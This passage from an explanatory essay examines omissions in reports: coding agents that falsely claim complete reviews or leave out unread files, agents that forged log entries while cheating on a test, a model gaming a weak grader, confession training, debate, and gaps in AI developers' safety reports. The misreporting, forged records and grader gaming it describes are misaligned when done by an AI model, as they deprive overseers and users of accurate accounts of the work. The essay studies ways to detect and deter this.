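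Compression is a poor explanation for why reports in Smyth and colleagues' test left out the unread files. Disclosing them takes only one sentence, and the agents had been asked in the prompt about the scope of the review. Saving space also can't explain why 409 reports included a false claim of completeness.

That leaves habit and intent, which are much harder to tell apart. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce the habit. Graders may prefer a confident report to one that admits a gap. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported, so nothing in training distinguished finishing a job from saying it was finished. Neither explanation requires an agent to plan to deceive, and the researchers didn't test either.

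An author who hides bad news should leave out more when there is more of it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. This small difference fits habit or compression better than intent, but it is weak evidence because developers also rewrite code that works.

A better experiment would change what the agent expects its reader to see. Researchers could give agents the same job, tell half of them that the user will read the full log, and compare the reports. An agent that omits things out of habit should write the same report either way, while one that conceals selectively should admit more when the reader can check. None of these studies included this comparison. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who found that reports drifted towards abandoned plans, say explicitly that their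 data do not show intent.

There is some evidence that agents can adapt to being checked. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into agents that hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their logs, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs contained clear signs of faked actions. Faking actions looks much more like deliberate concealment than leaving a file unmentioned does. But those agents were forging records during a cheating attempt, so the case is weak evidence about why an agent on an ordinary job fails to mention a gap.

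### Rewarding a model for confessing

If training rewards silence, developers can try to change the reward. OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs in Smyth and colleagues' test.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different approach, in which the model writes a second report, called a confession, after its answer. In it, the model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements. The model thus applies a form of enumerate-then-check to its own work.

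During training, a separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a test can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. In terms of the disclosure argument, the developer has removed the penalty for disclosing bad news.

A model could also try to fool the second grader, which scores its confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the task's grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Denying the cheating might also fool the confession grader half the time. But the model can point to the exact line where it cheated, and if the confession grader accepts that admission more than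 half the time, admitting it has a higher expected reward than denying it.

OpenAI tested this with a grader that was bad at counting. The model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the grader detected failures in the answers less reliably. The model's confessions became more accurate, although the same weak grader scored them, and eventually they reported nearly all of its failures.

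In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases rather than of those in which the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI says nearly all of these failures to confess came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake.

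Confessions should therefore work best for things the model knows but would otherwise leave out, and they can't reveal what it never noticed. Barak and colleagues add that a model may honestly answer what it is asked in a confession but not volunteer something nobody thought to ask about. A confession should reveal that the model left a file unread, since "review every file" is an explicit instruction. It may not reveal a risk such as the Django error unless the model counts warning the user as one of its instructions.

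*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a response on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the argument probably holds for today's models but doubts it will hold for much longer. A grader can easily check an admission, because the model shows where to look. If the model reports no problems, checking that report is as hard as checking the original work. A model that can predict which lies its grader will miss would then have less reason to be honest. OpenAI calls its results a proof of concept and did not train confessions at large scale.

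### Comparing a news story with its neighbours

A reader can't rely on the writer of a misleading news post to admit what it leaves out, but other outlets may have covered the same event. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses that coverage to work out what the post could be expected to include. Its system, OmiGraph, collects articles from the three days before the post and keeps those most similar to it. A language model then compares sentences from the post with sentences from the articles and notes whether the post omitted something and why. A neural network combines these notes with the output of an ordinary misinformation detector to decide whether the post is false.

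In one example, a post said that Chicago had adopted an official policy of protecting criminal immigrants. Other coverage reported that the city planned to sue the Trump administration over a threat to its funding, and quoted the mayor's defence of the city's police. OmiGraph identified this as missing context and inferred that the motive for omitting it was to obscure the reasons for the city's position.

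Wang and colleagues added OmiGraph to nine existing detectors and tested each in English and Chinese. F1 rose by 5.4 percentage points on average. The detector that gained the most was a language model prompted only to say whether each post was true. Without it, the average gain is about 4.2 points.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from finding real omissions. In another test, the researchers replaced the news coverage with material that a language model made up about what a post might have left out. With one basic detector on the English posts, real coverage raised F1 from 0.711 to 0.753, and the invented material raised it to 0.742, nearly three-quarters of the same gain. The labels record only whether a post was false, so the test can't show whether the omissions were identified correctly.

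The same applies to the motives. Removing the model's written explanations made the system less accurate, so they contain something useful for spotting false posts. But nobody asked the posts' authors why they had left anything out, and a language model that has to supply a motive can write a plausible one even when the omission was accidental.

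## How can an overseer catch omissions?

An overseer often has only one account of a piece of work, written by whoever did it, whereas a news reader can compare several outlets. The overseer may be a programmer reading a coding agent's report or a regulator reading an AI company's safety report, and she may hand some of the reading to another model.

### Writing the list before reading

Suppose an agent has moved a company's billing records to a new database. Before opening its report, the programmer can write down what she needs to know: which tests failed, which files the agent didn't read, whether any customer's balance changed, and how to undo the move. If she reads the report first, she will tend to judge it by the topics it covers, as people did with the fault trees that lacked branches.

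Numbered questions also make a missing answer easy to prove. In 2026, the office of US Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic about incidents in the company's model evaluations. A follow-up letter pointed out that Anthropic's reply had not addressed question 4, on whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before July 23. Anthropic could have answered a general request for information without mentioning the subject.

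Like any checklist, though, the list covers only what its writer thought of. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with and rate its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the filters were still off there, and later admitted that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". An outside reader would have needed to know about those platforms to ask about them.

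### Checking against evidence the author didn't write

An agent can leave a failed test out of its report, but the testing software still records the failure. The programmer can start from that record and check whether each important event appears in the report, as an auditor checks delivery notes against the accounts. Having the source document seems to help human reviewers a great deal. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* collects published detection rates for human reviewers that range from about 25% to 92%, depending partly on whether they had the source, although the higher rates also come from easier tasks.

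Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft of its August 2026 Risk Report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. After 24 minutes, Claude called the draft largely faithful but criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, a criticism no outsider could have made. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but didn't expand the report to address them. Claude noted the conflict of interest in reviewing an assessment of Claude models.

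Logs can have gaps too. The setting that switched off Anthropic's bioweapon filters also switched off the logging of flagged traffic, so a search of the logs would have found nothing. As with historical sources, an empty log is evidence that nothing happened only if the software would have recorded the event. Agents have also forged logs, so the overseer should use records that the agent can't edit.

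### Requiring explicit statements

The programmer can require the agent to complete sentences such as "Tests failed: ..." and "Files not read: ...", and she will notice if it leaves one blank. Like a manager who signs a statement for auditors, the agent can then hide a skipped file only by making a false statement ("none"), which a single log entry can disprove. Many agents in Smyth and colleagues' test falsely claimed a complete review, so she still needs to check the statement, but that is much easier than checking for omissions when the agent has made no statement.

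METR has used this approach with AI developers. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5 made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. METR also states at the start of its own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies involved made no redactions important to its conclusions, other than those noted. Without that statement, readers could not tell whether there were other important redactions.

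The wording of an assurance matters because "No tests failed" is true even if the agent ran no tests. The programmer should ask for "ran 212 of 212 tests, 0 failed". Outsiders can't check the wording of OpenAI's assurances this way because METR redacted the checklist's specific language from its public evaluation, as Sato explained on LessWrong.

Some claims are also too vague to disprove. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) observes that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. An overseer can use a log to disprove "we tested the released version", but can't disprove "the risk is low" with any single log entry.

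### Debate

These measures all depend on the overseer knowing what to ask. Debate instead relies on a second model, which has an incentive to point out what the first left out.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

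In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge prefers it. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

Bob's first answer contained nothing false, but it left out the passport. The judge hadn't thought of it either, and Alice brought it up because it could win her the debate. The judge might have felt sure of the answer after the first exchange, and again after Alice's objection. The debate therefore continues until one side has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind.

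For a report $x$, an objection $y$ and a question $q$, a debate with one objection tests whether

$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

Here $H$ is the judge's verdict, and $H = 1$ means the judge accepts the report. The formula determines whether there is a report that the judge would accept whatever the objection. Nobody can try every objection, but a strong opponent should choose the most damaging one it can find, so if that one fails, the others probably would too. The perfect adviser in Chen and colleagues' argument could rule only on hazards that the reviewer named, but an opponent in a debate names hazards itself.

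Debate also offers some protection against false alarms. If the opponent claims that the warehouse plan doesn't mention fire, the author can quote the sentence that does. If there is no such sentence, the author can only argue that the plan didn't need one, and the judge has to decide whether it did.

When a report gives only a total and that total is wrong, debate can locate the mistake. Irving and colleagues show this with a count of prime numbers, and the same method would work for tests. Suppose an agent reports that 12 of 1,024 tests failed, and an opponent who has seen the results knows that 13 did. The agent has to say how many failed in each half of the tests, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong count, which is then split the same way. After ten splits they disagree about a single test, and the judge looks up its result.

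All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

### Does debate help a judge who hasn't read the source?

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested debate with people. Two debaters had read a story, and a judge who hadn't read it saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Earlier experiments on the same kind of question, with only one or two turns, had found no significant benefit from debate. Judges in the newer study could respond between turns, which may be part of the reason debate helped.

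Language models can also be useful debaters. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which debates between models trained only to be persuasive still helped human and model judges find correct answers. A broader study by Kenton and colleagues found that debate generally beat a single adviser on tasks including maths, coding and logic puzzles.

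A single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time is a weak comparison, though. Recchia and colleagues point out that most of this research measured whether the judge reached the right verdict, not whether anyone identified the actual flaw. None of these experiments asked the debaters to find what a report had left out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its main finding in its title, so an overseer who saves money by having a small model judge debates may lose much of the benefit. In one set-up, the researchers gave model judges a prior belief and told them to revise it if the debate provided strong enough reasons. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debate made models less likely to exploit weaknesses in an AI grader. Those debates were about whether a final answer was correct,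 which is a more definite question than whether a report is complete.

### When the opponent doesn't mention the gap

An opponent can't raise a fact it doesn't have. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip whose result nobody ever reveals, which makes it useless to debate whether the coin landed heads or tails. If an agent deleted a customer's record, its opponent needs the log to find out. The opponent may also share the author's blind spots, as when six models all guessed the same unusual contract clauses wrong. This is especially likely if both are copies of the same model.

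Sometimes the opponent knows about an omission but gains nothing by mentioning it. If Alice and Bob recommend different trips and the traveller can't afford either, neither has a reason to say so, because it hurts both their answers. When the debate is about a report, the overseer can avoid this by rewarding the opponent for valid objections instead of asking it to defend a rival report.

Even a good opponent may mention only one gap. In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, the best strategy is to follow a single line of argument, and a debater who switches to another loses. An opponent could therefore defeat the warehouse plan by pointing out that it omits fire, and never mention toxic gas. The overseer would have to repeat the debate after each correction to find the other gaps.

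Recchia and colleagues describe another problem, that a debater may prefer an easily defended position to one that is more likely to be right. For example, an opponent with a vague but correct sense that a safety plan is missing something may instead complain about a trivial omission that it can prove.

### What a clean verdict is worth

Most overseers have more documents than they can check this closely, so they use a model to decide which ones to read. The two best methods for clinical notes had detection rates of 24.6% and 36.9%, with false-alarm rates of 2.7% and 6.2%. The table applies those rates to 1,000 documents, assuming the rates stay the same.

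| Documents with an omission | Method | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Omissions among unflagged documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Enumerate-then-check | 12 | 26 | 32% | 38 of 962 (3.9%) |
| 5% | Evolved prompt | 18 | 59 | 24% | 32 of 923 (3.4%) |
| 30% | Enumerate-then-check | 74 | 19 | 80% | 226 of 907 (25%) |
| 30% | Evolved prompt | 111 | 43 | 72% | 189 of 846 (22%) |

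The flags are useful even when most of them are wrong. At the 5% rate, an overseer who reads the 38 documents flagged by enumerate-then-check finds about 12 omissions, while 38 documents chosen at random would contain about two.

A clean verdict is worth much less. It lowers the chance of an omission from 5% to between 3% and 4%, or from 30% to between 22% and 25%. A reviewer's silence follows the same rule as an author's, so we multiply the prior odds by the ratio of the two chances of silence:

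$$\frac{P(\text{no flag}\mid\text{omission})}{P(\text{no flag}\mid\text{complete})}=\frac{1-0.246}{1-0.027}\approx 0.77$$

For the evolved prompt, the ratio is about 0.67. Both ratios are close enough to 1 that the overseer learns little when a method flags nothing. For that silence to lower the chance of an omission from 30% to 5%, a method with the evolved prompt's false-alarm rate would have to detect about 88% of omissions.

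These methods are worst at finding the omissions that remain, which include facts that the note restates elsewhere and, for enumerate-then-check, any fact that the model didn't grade as critical. Neither method checks for anything absent from the transcript, such as a question the doctor should have asked.

Running both methods would help a little. Together they flagged at least one flawed note in 84 of 112 consultations, compared with 77 for the evolved prompt alone. The overseer would also get the false alarms from both.

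The assumption that the rates carry over is doubtful, because they rose sharply on notes from commercial scribes. There, the evolved prompt flagged 85.1% of notes with omissions and 44.2% of notes without them. At those rates, if 5% of the 1,000 documents had omissions, only 1.4% of the unflagged documents would have one. But the overseer would have to read more than 460 flagged documents, and about nine in ten of them would have no omission.

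### What AI developers' safety reports leave out

Developers of the most capable models usually report on their safety tests in documents called model reports, model cards or system cards. Governments and researchers rely on these documents to judge whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for this part of the reports. Its 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological knowledge include how many questions a test had, how the developer graded it, which version of the model took it, which safeguards were on, and how human experts scored. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. A report gets partial credit for a minimum set of details and full credit for all or most of the rest. If publishing a detail would be dangerous,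 the developer can show it to an independent organisation and print that organisation's statement instead.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini report at least partly met no more than five of the 19 applicable criteria for any test, and the Opus 4 report no more than 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and eight of 22 for another. None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of how the developer drew out the model's best performance, or the results that would have changed its conclusions.

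Some of these omissions affect how readers interpret the scores. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

In the o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests no progress. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed that it had used the easier version, but not that this version might hide a difference between the models. The makers published their recommendation only after the o3 report came out.

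The audit covers only three reports, all older than STREAM, and the auditors helped write the standard. They also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so other reports from that period probably left out more.

Later audits have looked at many more models:

- *ES-Trace* (2026) scored the cards of 26 models that write code on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing. It found no evidence in 55% of the 518 combinations of model and aspect, and the most neglected aspects mainly concerned social and labour issues.
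- *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) examined documentation for 14 image and video generators. Only OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material, and several popular generators had no card.
- The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of 857 models released by nine Chinese companies, as China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports. For only nine were the results available by launch.

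These figures measure what companies disclose. A company may have run tests or installed safeguards without writing about them, as the studies of Chinese models and image generators both acknowledge.

What a model card contains depends heavily on its developer. *ES-Trace* found that disclosure varied mainly between model families, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety language was more closely related to the developer's identity than to the model's popularity or technical features. Comparing a new card with other developers' cards is therefore a better way to find what its developer always omits than comparing it with that developer's earlier cards, which have the same gaps. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists eight developers' tests under the same headings.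 According to its entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither Anthropic nor outside testers evaluated chemical risk.

Outside reviewers with access to confidential material can catch more omissions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted version of its report, so METR could judge the redactions as well as the argument. But a reviewer may find a gap and be unable to publish it. METR (2026) disclosed that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that both companies had sought control over what outside evaluators publish. OpenAI said its cuts protected confidential information.

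### Filling in the list without the substance

Authors can use a public list to see what to include, but also to see how little they can write and still pass. If the warehouse's insurer starts requiring a section on fire, the owner can write "Fire risks will be managed appropriately" and satisfy a reviewer who checks only for the heading. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found the same problem in safety sections, which often say that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how the developer tested it or when it failed.

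STREAM's detailed criteria make this harder, but McCaslin and colleagues state that the criteria assess the quality of reporting, not of the tests. A developer could get full marks for describing a useless test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes another reporting system, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as evidence that their evaluations are good.

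An overseer can ask for details that an author can't supply without having done the work. The insurer could ask how large a battery fire the sprinklers can control, and which test showed it. STREAM's question about what result would have changed the developer's conclusion works in a similar way.

The overseer can also keep some questions off the published list. Penalising an author for not answering an unasked question would be unfair, so the overseer should raise these as follow-ups. An owner who has planned for fire can answer quickly, while one who only filled in the heading will have to start planning. The questions stop being a surprise once authors have seen them, so the overseer needs a supply of new ones.

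The overseer can also check a random selection of answers against the underlying evidence. Suppose a report fills in all 28 items on a list, but six of the answers have no supporting evidence. If she checks five items at random, she has a 73% chance of finding at least one of the six. If only one answer is unsupported, her chance is 18%, so sampling is much better at catching repeated omissions than a single, carefully chosen one.

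The sample also has to include material the model didn't flag. When Anthropic investigated its contractor platforms, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Staff read 62 of these that had no obvious innocent source, plus 30 chosen at random from those produced by deliberate safety testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the model had flagged all 92, so reading them couldn't reveal what it missed among the 133 million exchanges.

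To find out what a model misses, the overseer has to read some of the documents it did not flag. In the example with omissions in 30% of documents, 50 unflagged documents chosen at random would contain about 12 omissions, enough to show that the model often misses them. If she found none in 50, she could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 6%, provided she noticed every omission in the documents she read. The physicians who checked messages to patients missed at least two-thirds, so she should treat the number she finds as a minimum.
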